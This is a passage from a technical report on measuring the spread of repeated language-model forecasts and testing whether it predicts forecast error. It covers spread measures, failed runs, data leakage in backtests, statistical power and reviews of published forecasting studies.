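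| Fezzi | One identical prompt without search, using four models | 6 runs on 150 cancer trials | Median 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Graham and colleagues | One identical prompt with search, using GPT-5.4 | 3 runs on 6,075 survey responses | Mean 2.2 |

The low figures for AuditForecast partly reflect its instructions. The system first looks for a statistical model that suits the question, uses it to calculate a base probability, and then adjusts for factors the model leaves out. For questions about ranges of stock prices, 92% of its forecasts used the same type of formula. The runs differed mainly in where they got their estimate of volatility, meaning how much the price tends to move. In the Apple forecast, a blend of two volatility estimates gave a base probability of 23.6%, while the estimates used separately would have given 22.6% and 24.4%. Runs that share a formula can't differ much at this step,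 even if the formula is wrong.

Cao and colleagues also found that the spread was below 10 points for 94% to 96% of the 50 questions, so only two or three had a wider spread. Testing whether a wide spread predicts larger errors would require far more questions.

In Murphy's experiment, every run on a market question had the market price in its prompt, which probably pulled the forecasts together. The agent had no market price for the WorldAtlas question. Failed runs may also explain part of the drop from 9.4 to 3.0 points. Without the summary, a failed run counted as a forecast of 50%, but with the summary the agent could fall back on its latest probability.

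The medians for the cancer trials don't show the extreme cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same answer in all six runs on 43% of the trials, but on 21% its answers included both a 0 and a 100, which makes the spread at least 29 points. Its mean spread was therefore at least 6 points, although its median was about 2.

Memorization may also have kept these spreads small. When Fezzi gave Claude only a trial's design, without its title or public registry number, Claude returned the exact number for 69% of the 675 trials in the main sample. A model that has memorized a trial's result can repeat it consistently without any skill at forecasting.

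Graham and colleagues report that about 96% of the variance in their predictions lay between survey responses, and only 4% between repeated calls for the same response. These shares depend on how much the questions differ. The same two-point scatter between repeated calls would be a much larger share of the variance if all the predictions lay between 50 and 60. In the prompt, they also gave the model up to 12 of the officer's earlier answers and any earlier predictions of its own, and instructed it to stay consistent with them unless new information clearly pointed elsewhere, which would keep repeated answers close together.

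### Measures of spread

The standard deviation can be calculated by dividing by the number of runs, n, or by n − 1. Dividing by n − 1 raises the supplier's spread from 19 points to 21. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides by the full number of systems when it sorts questions by how much those systems disagree. The choice doesn't change the order of questions that all have the same number of runs, but it matters when comparing studies. Dividing by n − 1 makes the standard deviation 22% larger with three runs and 5% larger with ten.

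A more important choice is the scale. The table below compares the supplier's runs with two other hypothetical sets, using n − 1 throughout.

| Measure | 1, 2, 5, 10 and 2% | 40, 50, 60, 45 and 55% | Supplier: 35, 50, 55, 70 and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of probabilities | 0.037 | 0.079 | 0.209 |
| Standard deviation of log-odds | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Range | 9 points | 20 points | 55 points |
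| Runs below 50% / above 50% | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Concentration of a fitted Beta distribution (higher means closer agreement) | 27 | 39 | 4.5 |

The runs near 50% have twice the spread of the low runs in probability but only a third as much in log-odds, because log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. A small change in a probability p changes the log-odds by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, a factor of 4 at 50% and 26 at 4%. In log-odds, the low runs are spread nearly as widely as the supplier's.

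The right scale for measuring spread depends on how the forecasts will be used. For predicting Brier scores, the standard deviation of the probabilities is the natural starting point, because its square is how much worse the Brier score is, on average, when using a single run instead of the mean of the runs. For an insurer, disagreement between low probabilities matters more than disagreement near 50%. Raising the chance of a payout from 1% to 10% makes the expected cost ten times as high, while raising it from 40% to 60% increases the expected cost by only half.

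The range is easy to explain, but it depends only on the two most extreme runs. It also tends to grow as runs are added, so ranges from different numbers of runs are not comparable. For forecasts that follow a bell curve, the average range is about 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten.

Counting the runs on each side of 50% is useful if a decision changes at that point. If the supplier would build up extra stock at any probability above 30%, it should count the runs on each side of 30% instead. All five of its runs are above 30%, so they all support building up extra stock. The count doesn't measure how far apart forecasts are, so a split at 50% groups a forecast of 51% with one of 99% rather than one of 49%.

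A Beta distribution is a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. A simple way to fit one is to match the mean m and variance v of the runs, which gives it a concentration of

m(1 − m)/v − 1

The largest variance that runs with mean m can have is m(1 − m), so this measure gives their scatter relative to the maximum possible. Like log-odds, it ranks the low runs as more scattered than the runs near 50%, but the difference is much smaller. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) also measures uncertainty by the variance of a Beta distribution, but a separately trained program predicts that distribution, so its width need not match the scatter of any runs.

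Researchers who study factual errors in language models often use semantic entropy. They sample several answers to a question, such as what the capital of Australia is, and group the answers that mean the same thing, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go in one group. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero if every answer falls in one group and highest if each answer has its own group. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses a simpler method. It extracts the final answer from each of ten runs and counts how many match.

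We don't need to group probabilities and compute their entropy, because we can measure the distance between them directly. If each different number formed its own group, runs of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62% would have the same entropy as runs of 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95%. If the groups were "more likely than not" and "less likely than not," the entropy would depend only on how many runs fall on each side of 50%.

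Grouping by meaning is more useful for the reasons behind the forecasts. Cao and colleagues used a language model to match the factors that AuditForecast listed in its five runs, such as "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" and "pinning at the 320 threshold on ..." In 86% to 88% of the matched groups, the runs agreed on whether the factor made the event more or less likely. The supplier could use the same method to check whether five forecasts of 60% rest on incompatible arguments, which their spread of zero would not show.

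### The number of runs

The measured spread is an estimate. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the standard error of the spread is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)) of its value, where n is the number of runs. That is 50% with three runs, 35% with five and 24% with ten. Reducing it to 10% takes about 51 runs.

The 20-point spread on the WorldAtlas question therefore has a standard error of about 7 points. For five runs, a 95% interval extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured spread, so a question with a measured spread of 4 points could plausibly have a spread anywhere from 2.4 to 11.5 points over a very large number of runs. Anyone who ranks questions by the spread of five runs will put many of them in the wrong order, which weakens any relationship with error that a test might find.

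The bell curve describes the runs poorly when they fall into separate groups, as DeepSeek's did. Suppose one run in five follows a skeptical line of reasoning like the one about static maps. A sample of three runs will include no skeptical run 51% of the time, a sample of five 33% and a sample of ten 11%. In those cases, the sampled runs may agree closely.

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studies the simpler case in which each call to a model returns only yes or no, and looks at the chance that a call disagrees with the model's most common answer. Small samples understate this chance because the majority answer is taken to be whichever came up more in the sample. If a model answers yes exactly half the time, the true rate is 50%, but the less common answer in a sample of five calls will make up only 31% of them on average.

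Nowak also works out how to divide a budget of B calls between questions and repeats. A worst-case bound on the error is smallest with about √(πB/8) questions and √(8B/π) calls for each. For 1,000 calls, that is about 20 questions with 50 calls each. This split would be bad for testing whether spread predicts forecast error, because 20 outcomes are far too few to compare with the spread. Forecasts also need fewer repeats, because a probability carries more information than a yes or no.

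Five to ten runs per question seems a reasonable compromise. Murphy puts the cost of five runs on each of 400 questions at about $250, or 12.5 cents per run. At that price, increasing from five runs to ten would cost the supplier about 60 cents, which is trivial for a decision about its stock, but would add $625 to the cost of a test on 1,000 questions.

### Failed runs, rounding and clipping

Sometimes a run ends without a usable probability because the program times out or the answer is unreadable. Murphy's software could record such a run as 50%. If the other four runs all give 95%, the recorded 50% lowers the mean of the five to 86% and creates a spread of 20 points, about the same as in the WorldAtlas example, even though the four actual forecasts were identical.

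If every run fails, the same rule sets all the forecasts to 50%, so their spread is zero. In an early experiment with the model Kimi K2.5, Murphy's agent submitted a forecast in only 6.2% of its runs on market questions when it kept no running summary. If the failures were independent, all five runs would have failed on about 73% of the questions. Murphy left the Kimi results out of the comparison because they reflected both the quality of the forecasts and the handling of failures.

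Failed runs are best left out of the calculation and their number reported separately, since frequent failures may mean that a question is hard to research. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* uses a case only if at least five of the ten runs have a readable answer. Failures can be too rare to matter. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which drew five forecasts for each of 965 questions, no model had more than 0.27% of its forecasts missing or unreadable.

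Rounding can hide small differences or exaggerate them. Fezzi's prompts asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Rounding to whole numbers hardly affects the standard deviation in probability when the forecasts vary by several points. But in log-odds, the step from 1% to 2% is 0.70, while the step from 50% to 51% is only 0.04. If a model's forecasts vary between 1.4% and 1.6%, rounding them to 1% and 2% makes their spread in log-odds look much larger than it is.

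Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers usually clip them, replacing extreme values with fixed limits. The size of a jump between the extremes then depends on the limits chosen. DeepSeek's jumps between 0 and 100% measure 10.6 in log-odds with limits of 0.5% and 99.5%, which Fezzi used when recalibrating forecasts, and 5.9 with limits of 5% and 95%.

Clipping can also erase disagreement. Raising every forecast below 5% to 5% would turn the low runs in the earlier table into 5, 5, 5, 10 and 5%. Their spread in log-odds would fall from 0.94 to 0.33, which is almost the same as the spread of the runs near 50%. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* avoids this problem by applying its 5% limit only after pooling.

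Murphy's agent clips the forecast from each run, and the bounds depend on how the run ends. A submitted forecast of 1% becomes 2%, but the same forecast becomes 5% if the run hits its limit before the agent submits. Two runs that both reached 1% could therefore end up three percentage points apart. Researchers who save the original forecasts can calculate the spread from them and clip only the pooled forecast.

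## Designing a test on resolved questions

The supplier's question about the 2023 strike would be a poor test of a current model. The model's training data includes news of the strike, so five runs would probably all give close to 100%, and the spread and the Brier score would both be near zero. A test full of such questions would seem to show that agreement predicts accuracy, although the model was only recalling outcomes.

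Even a moderate share of leaked questions can create a strong relationship between spread and error. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions have leaked, and the model forecasts their outcomes correctly with near certainty. On the other 800, the pooled forecast has an average Brier score of 0.20 at every level of spread. The leaked questions have almost no spread, so they all land in the low-spread half, which averages about 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the high-spread half. Comparing only questions with similar pooled forecasts would shrink this gap but might not remove it. Among forecasts near 95%, for example, all the leaked events happen, but perhaps only 85% of the others do.

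### Choosing questions

In the cleanest test, researchers save a model's forecasts on questions that are still open and score them once the outcomes are known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, consider this ideal but note that it can take months or years. Most researchers therefore run backtests, in which a model forecasts events whose outcomes the researchers already know, supposedly using only information from before a chosen date.

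Developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge should end, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is only approximate. OpenAI gave a cutoff of October 2023 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Yet when the prompt said that the model's knowledge ran to November, it correctly dated a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi to November 15, 2023. (The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.) Leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff gives some protection against testing a model on outcomes in its training data, and using only outcomes from after the model's release is safer still. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gives each model its own test period. The period starts a month after the reported cutoff for GPT-5.5 but only a day after it for GPT-6 Astra,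 which leaves no margin for error in the cutoff.

Test questions should be chosen by the date their outcomes became knowable, which can be earlier than the date the results were published. Fezzi sorted cancer trials by the year their results appeared on a public registry. Even in the newest group, every trial had reached its main completion date before Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff, and Claude could name the exact registry number of 66% of them. Fezzi then used trials whose status became final only after GPT-5.5's cutoff. The chance that GPT-5.5 gave a completed trial a higher forecast than a stopped one was 65% for these trials, down from 84% for the older ones, although the newer trials may also have been harder. All of Fezzi's repeated runs were on the older trials, so they don't measure the spread of forecasts for outcomes that became knowable only after the cutoff.

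The question's background text can also reveal the outcome. For a stopped trial, the registry's enrollment field gives the number of patients who joined before it stopped. The median was 96 patients for stopped trials and 296 for completed ones, so a low number is a strong hint that the trial stopped. Fezzi recommends comparing each field with earlier versions of the record to find fields that have changed.

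Search engines are another source of leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got an article on the Electoral College, probably because the engine's ranking reflected the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Murphy limited searches by date, had a second model screen the results, cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked the pages that would show the answer. In an audit, another model still flagged 1.5% of the results that the agent saw, and these affected 14 of the 76 questions that involved a web search.

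The choice of questions can leak the answer even if the model doesn't search for it. If a collection contains only questions that resolved by the end of 2023, it can include "Will the autoworkers strike before 2030?" only if the answer is yes, because otherwise the question would still be open. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another were trivial to forecast for a similar reason. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions that would have resolved by the time of the test whether the answer was yes or no.

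Wrongly recorded outcomes tend to have the opposite effect and hide a real relationship. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the recorded outcome is no, but 0.96 if the outcome is mistakenly recorded as yes. If 2% of the outcomes are wrong, the average score of such forecasts rises by about 0.02, while forecasts of 50% score the same as before. Low-spread forecasts are often confident, so these mistakes mostly raise the error of the low-spread group. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for questions that a search-based system resolved automatically.

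### Fixing the procedure in advance

Before looking at any outcomes, researchers should write down the model version, the prompt, the number of runs, the measure of spread, the treatment of failed runs, the pooling rule and the main comparison. Otherwise they can try several versions and report only the one with the most favorable result.

The pooling rule alone can decide whether agreement appears to predict accuracy. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied forecasts of price changes over about three months for 232 shares, currencies and other assets. Seven "frameworks", all Gemini models with different instructions, forecast each asset's price change on four dates. (Ramdowar founded the company that develops the system.) When at least six of the seven agreed on the direction, their mean forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But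 when Ramdowar scored the direction that most frameworks chose, instead of the direction of the mean, accuracy in the low-agreement cases rose to 54% and the apparent benefit of agreement disappeared.

The test should score the pooled forecast, because the error of single runs rises with their spread by arithmetic alone. With five runs, a fifth of this effect remains after pooling, adding 0.008 to the score for a spread of 20 points and 0.0005 for a spread of 5 points. A gap of 0.0075 between questions with these two spreads could therefore come from random scatter that more runs would average out. Researchers can estimate the contribution of this scatter from each question's variance and report the gap with and without it.

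### Separating spread from the pooled forecast

The test should mainly check whether spread helps predict error once the pooled forecast is known. Spread and Brier scores both tend to be larger near 50%, so a test that mixes near-certain events with events near 50% will show a relationship even if spread adds no further information. Paleka and colleagues warn that Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates.

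Question sets often mix different types of question. Murphy's agent scored about 0.026 on ForecastBench's market questions and 0.139 on its database questions. If the agent's forecasts also vary more between runs on database questions, combining the two types would produce a correlation between spread and error that might not exist within either type. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) discusses a similar artifact, which arises when researchers correlate the change in a forecast with its starting value.

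In Ramdowar's data, the mean forecast missed the actual price change by an average of 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the frameworks disagreed least, and by 21.1 points in the quarter where they disagreed most. Predicting no price change would have missed by nearly the same amounts, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The frameworks disagreed more about volatile assets, whose prices are harder to forecast by any method. After an adjustment for past volatility and other factors, disagreement had almost no association with error.

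However, this comparison could only have shown a small effect. The typical forecast was for a change of about 3 points, so its error could differ from the no-change forecast's by at most about 3 points.

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can use a market price from the time of the forecast as the baseline. They subtract the price's Brier score from the pooled forecast's on each question and check whether the difference grows with spread. They can also compare the scores of high-spread and low-spread questions whose pooled forecasts fall in the same narrow band, such as 70% to 80%.

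With enough questions, a regression uses the data more efficiently. Let L be the log-odds of the pooled forecast and s the spread. The model is

log-odds of the event = a + b × L + c × s × L

A wide spread is not evidence for yes or no, so s appears only multiplied by L, where it makes the forecast more or less extreme. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = −2, events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time when the spread is zero and about 70% of the time when the spread is 20 points. If c = 0, spread adds no information in this model. A positive c means forecasts with a wide spread should be more extreme, which could happen if the spread comes mostly from outliers.

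Researchers should fit the regression on one set of questions and check on a later set whether including spread lowers the Brier score. They should keep all versions of a question in the same set. When Murphy tested a method of correcting forecasts, the data used for fitting could include the same question at other dates and horizons, so Murphy warns that the results may be optimistic.

### Four ways to present the results

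A rank correlation orders the questions by spread and by Brier score and measures how well the two orders match, from −1 to 1. It ignores the size of the errors, so a few very bad forecasts can't dominate it as they can an average. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for example, the experts' mean Brier score was 0.157 but their median was 0.0225.

In an extreme case, the rank correlation can have the wrong sign. Suppose the low-spread forecasts are all 2% and the high-spread ones are all 15%.

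| | Low spread, forecast 2% | High spread, forecast 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events that happen | 5% | 2% |
| Score if the event does not happen | 0.0004 | 0.0225 |
| Score if the event happens | 0.9604 | 0.7225 |
| Average Brier score | 0.048 | 0.037 |

A random high-spread question has a worse score than a random low-spread one 95% of the time, so the rank correlation between spread and error is strongly positive. But the low-spread forecasts have the higher average error.

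Another option is to plot the Brier score against ranked spread. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* did this for 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, using the variance of three or ten forecasts and smoothing the curve with a moving window of 300 questions. Neighboring points on the curve share nearly all their questions, and the data contain only five full windows that don't overlap. If question-level scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, two such windows must differ by about 0.03 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The plot also does not control for the pooled forecast, which matters because 83% of the events did not happen, so low forecasts, which have little room to scatter, would usually have scored well.

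A retention curve shows how the average error on the remaining questions changes as researchers drop the questions with the widest spread first. It suits a user who can decline to act on some forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a low error came from a skilled forecast or an easy question. Keeping the quarter of Ramdowar's cases with the least disagreement lowered the average error from 15.2 to 10.3 points. Keeping the quarter with the lowest past volatility, which can be calculated without AI, lowered it to 8.0. For yes-or-no questions, researchers should compare the curve with one that drops the forecasts closest to 50% first. If the two curves are the same, researchers didn't need the spread to choose which forecasts to drop.

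Calibration curves drawn separately for high-spread and low-spread questions come closest to answering the supplier's question. Each curve shows how often events happen at each level of the pooled forecast. If forecasts of 80% come true less often when the runs scatter, the high-spread curve will be lower at that level. But each point may depend on few questions. With 30 questions and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. The curves can also differ when both groups are perfectly calibrated, because their average forecasts can differ within the same range. Between 70% and 80%, for example, low-spread forecasts might average 78% and high-spread forecasts 72%.

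Researchers can double the number of questions per group by restating each forecast below 50% as a forecast of the opposite outcome, so that a 20% chance of a strike becomes an 80% chance of no strike. Curves drawn from the restated forecasts still show overconfidence, but they no longer show whether the model overestimates or underestimates the chance of yes.

### How much scores vary between questions

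Murphy measured where the variation in forecasting performance comes from, using the Brier Index of single runs. Twelve system configurations each made five runs on 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance, differences between configurations for 2.7%, and the residual for the remaining 35.1%.

The 62% that the analysis attributes to the question includes both bad luck and any error that all twelve configurations share, so it does not measure irreducible error. An example of bad luck is when an event with a true chance of 10% happens and every sensible forecast scores badly.

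Murphy points out that the residual combines variation between runs with differences in which questions suit which configuration. Suppose two events both happen. One configuration always gives 90% for the first and 60% for the second, and another always gives 60% and 90%. Neither varies from run to run, but all the variance in their scores ends up in the residual, because the two configurations have the same average score and so do the two questions.

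Even a pure measure of run-to-run variation would not show whether pooled forecasts are worse on questions where the runs vary more. The analysis is still useful for planning a test because it shows that scores differ greatly between questions. The high-spread and low-spread groups contain different questions, so a small test could easily find a gap in scores by chance.

### The number of questions

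Suppose the researchers divide their questions into a high-spread half and a low-spread half and compare the average Brier scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores within each half and δ the gap they want to detect. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

questions. With σ = 0.18 and δ = 0.03, this is about 565 in each half, or 1,130 in total.

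The value of 0.18 may be too low. The expert forecasters' average score had a standard error of 0.0189 on 157 questions and 0.0309 on another 41. Multiplying each standard error by the square root of the number of questions gives standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.20. The table shows how many questions each half needs.

| Gap in Brier score | σ = 0.18 | σ = 0.20 | σ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 203 | 251 | 362 |
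| 0.03 | 565 | 698 | 1,005 |
| 0.02 | 1,272 | 1,570 | 2,260 |
| 0.01 | 5,086 | 6,279 | 9,042 |

A gap of 0.03 is not especially small. If every pooled forecast were 80%, events in the high-spread half would have to happen 5 percentage points less often than events in the other half to produce it. If every pooled forecast were 60%, the difference would have to be 15 points.

With σ = 0.18, a test on the 50 questions for which Cao and colleagues repeated their forecasts could reliably detect only gaps of 0.14 or more. Using the 1,614 questions in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* would lower that threshold to 0.025, and using 3,000 questions, the number Li and colleagues drew from Polymarket, would lower it to 0.018. Small samples are also a problem for ordinary comparisons between forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, describes the statistical power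 of its own 50-round evaluation as marginal.

The two halves must also differ enough in spread, which they might not in a set like Cao and colleagues', where few forecasts scattered widely. Comparing the top and bottom quarters would increase the difference but use only half the questions. The regression doesn't require this choice because it uses every question's spread.

Running a model more times on each question does little to make up for having too few questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variance of test scores into variance between questions and variance between a model's answers to the same question. More runs reduce only the variance between answers. Researchers who compare two models can also cancel much of the variance between questions by giving both models the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging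 repeated answers and also pairing questions lowers the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. A test of spread can't pair questions this way, because each question falls in only one half, high-spread or low-spread. Subtracting a market price's Brier score on each question partly makes up for this, because an unlikely outcome worsens both scores.

### Related questions and repeated horizons

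The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Murphy's 400 questions came from two dates and included only 355 distinct ones. The 200 database questions also had several horizons, which give 591 outcomes if counted separately. A typical one might be whether a share price will be higher after 7, 30 and 90 days, and a crash in the first week could affect all three answers.

If each question has m horizons and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the researchers need about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many outcomes as they would if the scores were independent. With three horizons and a correlation of 0.5, they need twice as many, so the 591 outcomes would provide only as much information as about 300 independent ones.

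Questions with different wording can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues point out that many political and economic questions for 2025 depended on who won the 2024 US presidential election. In another of their examples, a single vote settles 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope.

A common remedy is to draw whole groups of related questions at random, with replacement, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the gap varies. Ramdowar drew whole assets, each with all four of its outcomes. This accounts for links between one asset's outcomes, but not for events that move the entire market. The four forecast periods also overlapped. Keeping the least volatile assets beat keeping those with the least disagreement by 2.3 points overall, but by only 0.02 points when Ramdowar left out one of the four forecast dates.

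Alur and colleagues found that scores from a single run per question varied considerably from one run to the next, even when averaged over 1,610 questions, and that error bars based only on the choice of questions greatly understate this variation. Drawing a second set of runs on some of the questions would show whether those with a wide spread in the first set also have one in the second.

### A checklist for published claims

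- Did the outcomes become knowable only after the model's release, or at least several months after its training cutoff?
- Could the researchers have confirmed either answer to every question by the time of the test?
- Did they choose the number of runs, the measure of spread and the pooling rule before seeing the outcomes?
- How many runs failed, and did any of them count as 50%?
- Is the reported error that of the pooled forecast or of single runs?
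- Does the relationship hold among questions of the same type with similar pooled forecasts?
- Does spread work better than the distance of the pooled forecast from 50%?
- How many distinct questions are there, and do the error bars treat related ones as a group?
- Did the result hold on later questions that played no part in the original analysis?
- If the researchers found no relationship, was the test large enough to detect a useful one?

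## What tests on resolved questions have found

Researchers were already collecting several forecasts per question in 2024, but they averaged them to improve accuracy and did not test whether spread predicts error. The most direct test, from May 2026, found larger errors on questions where the repeated forecasts varied more, but it did not compare questions with similar pooled forecasts. The result may therefore only reflect that spread and error both tend to be larger when the pooled forecast is closer to 50%.

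### Two studies from 2024

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that forecast from news articles. For each question, it generated search queries, collected articles from before the chosen forecast date, and summarized the 15 most relevant. It then made six forecasts from these summaries, three with GPT-4 under different instructions and three with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on forecasts that beat the human crowd. The pooled forecast was a weighted mean that gave half the usual weight to the forecast furthest from the median.

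"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" tested a forecasting system on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. The questions all opened after the models' training data ended. The system's pooled forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd (lower is better).

On the 840 questions that Halawi and colleagues used to tune the system, the six forecasts scored 0.1676 on average, and their unweighted mean scored 0.1656. By the ambiguity decomposition, the difference of 0.0020 equals the average variance of the forecasts, which corresponds to a spread of about 4.5 percentage points.

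The researchers also looked for conditions under which the system would beat the crowd, and settled on three: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the date was early in the question's life, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. When all three held, the system scored 0.240, better than the crowd's 0.247. The crowd was weak on these questions, and the system's score was also much worse than its overall 0.179.

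The system was more accurate on questions with more articles. With at least five relevant articles, its score was 0.175 instead of 0.179 (lower is better). The crowd's score was also better on these questions, at 0.142 instead of 0.149, so questions with more news coverage were probably easier for everyone.

None of the conditions used the spread of the six forecasts, although the test set was large enough to try it. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.18, comparing the high-spread half of the 914 questions with the low-spread half could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.033 in average score.

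In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) instead pooled forecasts from twelve different models. They asked each model 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament three times, within 48 hours of each question opening. This gave 1,007 forecasts, with another 109 missing because of technical problems or refusals. The median of all the forecasts for each question had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median forecast of the human crowd, drawn from the tournament's 925 participants. The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance.

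The models' forecasts were biased toward yes, averaging 57% when only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The spread of the forecasts does not reflect a bias that all the models share, because adding five points to every forecast leaves the differences between them unchanged. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a similar shared error in models' trading calls, which were biased toward rising prices.

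The study had too few questions, at 31, to settle whether spread predicts error. The pooled forecasts' scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, so comparing the 15 or 16 questions with the widest spread against the rest could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.12 or more, which is over half the average score. The spread would also have been hard to interpret because the models differed so much in ability. GPT-4 scored 0.15 and Cohere's Coral 0.38, so on some questions a wide spread may only mean that Coral gave a bad answer. The hypotheses that Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered for this experiment were about average accuracy, not disagreement.

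In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 were asked for a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and then told the median human forecast. When that median fell inside a model's range, GPT-4 narrowed its range from 18 percentage points to 14 on average, and Claude 2 from 12 to 8. Claude 2 started with narrower ranges than GPT-4 but was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.17, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

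### The most direct test

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues compared the variance of seven models' repeated forecasts with the Brier score on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after all the models' training data ended. Each model gave one forecast at a temperature of 0, then ten at a temperature of 1 (three for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). The models could not search for news, so the runs differed only in their reasoning and in the facts they recalled.

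For comparison, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence in their forecasts from 0 to 1. They then ranked the questions by each measure of uncertainty and plotted a smoothed curve of the Brier score against each ranking.

Stated confidence had no consistent relationship with error, but questions with higher variance generally had worse scores. Variance was less good at separating larger errors from smaller ones among the high-variance questions. The parts supplier's question would probably be in this group, since its five runs have a spread of 19 points.

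Dai and colleagues present this result only as curves. Their appendix has the same plots for three more models, with similar patterns, but no correlations, slopes or error bars. They also do not specify whether they plotted the scores of the pooled forecasts or of the single forecasts at temperature zero. This matters because a single forecast tends to do worse where the spread is wide, even if the pooled forecast does not.

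The larger problem is that the analysis does not control for the pooled forecast, so ranking questions by variance partly ranks them by how close their pooled forecasts are to 50%.

This could explain why variance was less informative at the high end. A calibrated forecaster's expected score rises from 0.05 to 0.21 between forecasts of 5% and 30%, but only from 0.21 to 0.25 between 30% and 50%. If most of the high-variance questions had forecasts between 30% and 70%, their average scores would be similar whatever their variance. The published curves can't show whether this happened. Dai and colleagues could check by comparing questions in their existing data whose pooled forecasts fall in the same narrow band.

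The models were also poor forecasters. The table gives their average Brier scores, along with those of a correction method that the researchers developed.

| Model | Forecast at temperature zero | Mean of 3 or 10 runs | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.137 |
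| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.136 |

Only 17% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave 17% to every question would have scored about 0.141. None of the pooled forecasts in the table did better. They did contain some information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, Claude's pooled forecast was higher for the one that happened about 74% of the time. But the forecasts were too overconfident for this to improve their scores.

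Spread may relate to error differently in a system that searches for news and forecasts well. Without search, a model's forecasts may vary mostly on topics it knows little about, and searching would fill many of those gaps. The remaining spread might come from the model weighing evidence differently each time, and that spread need not be related to error in the same way.

The table also suggests that the typical spread ranged from roughly 5 points for Claude to 13 points for Qwen3 8B, assuming a forecast at temperature zero is about as accurate as a typical run at temperature 1.

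### A calibrator trained on human forecasts

The correction method, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, is a separate small language model with about a billion parameters. It takes a question's text and another model's forecast, and returns a probability distribution over the event's true chance. The distribution's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance is the estimate of uncertainty. For the supplier, it might turn a forecast of 60% into a distribution with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

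The distribution is a mixture of five Beta distributions, which lets it have more than one peak. A single Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The method is named after a two-step model that first draws an event's true chance from the Beta distribution and then draws yes or no with that chance. The overall probability of yes is the mean of the Beta distribution.

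This makes training difficult, because outcomes give information about the mean but not the width. A Beta distribution with α = 30 and β = 20 has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. One with α = 3 and β = 2 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 20 points. Both give a yes outcome a probability of 60%, so neither a yes nor a no is evidence for one over the other.

The researchers therefore added human forecasts to the training, which penalizes the calibrator both for giving a low probability to what happened and for differing from a histogram of human forecasts on the same question. If people's forecasts on a question range from 20% to 90%, the calibrator learns to return a wide distribution for similar questions.

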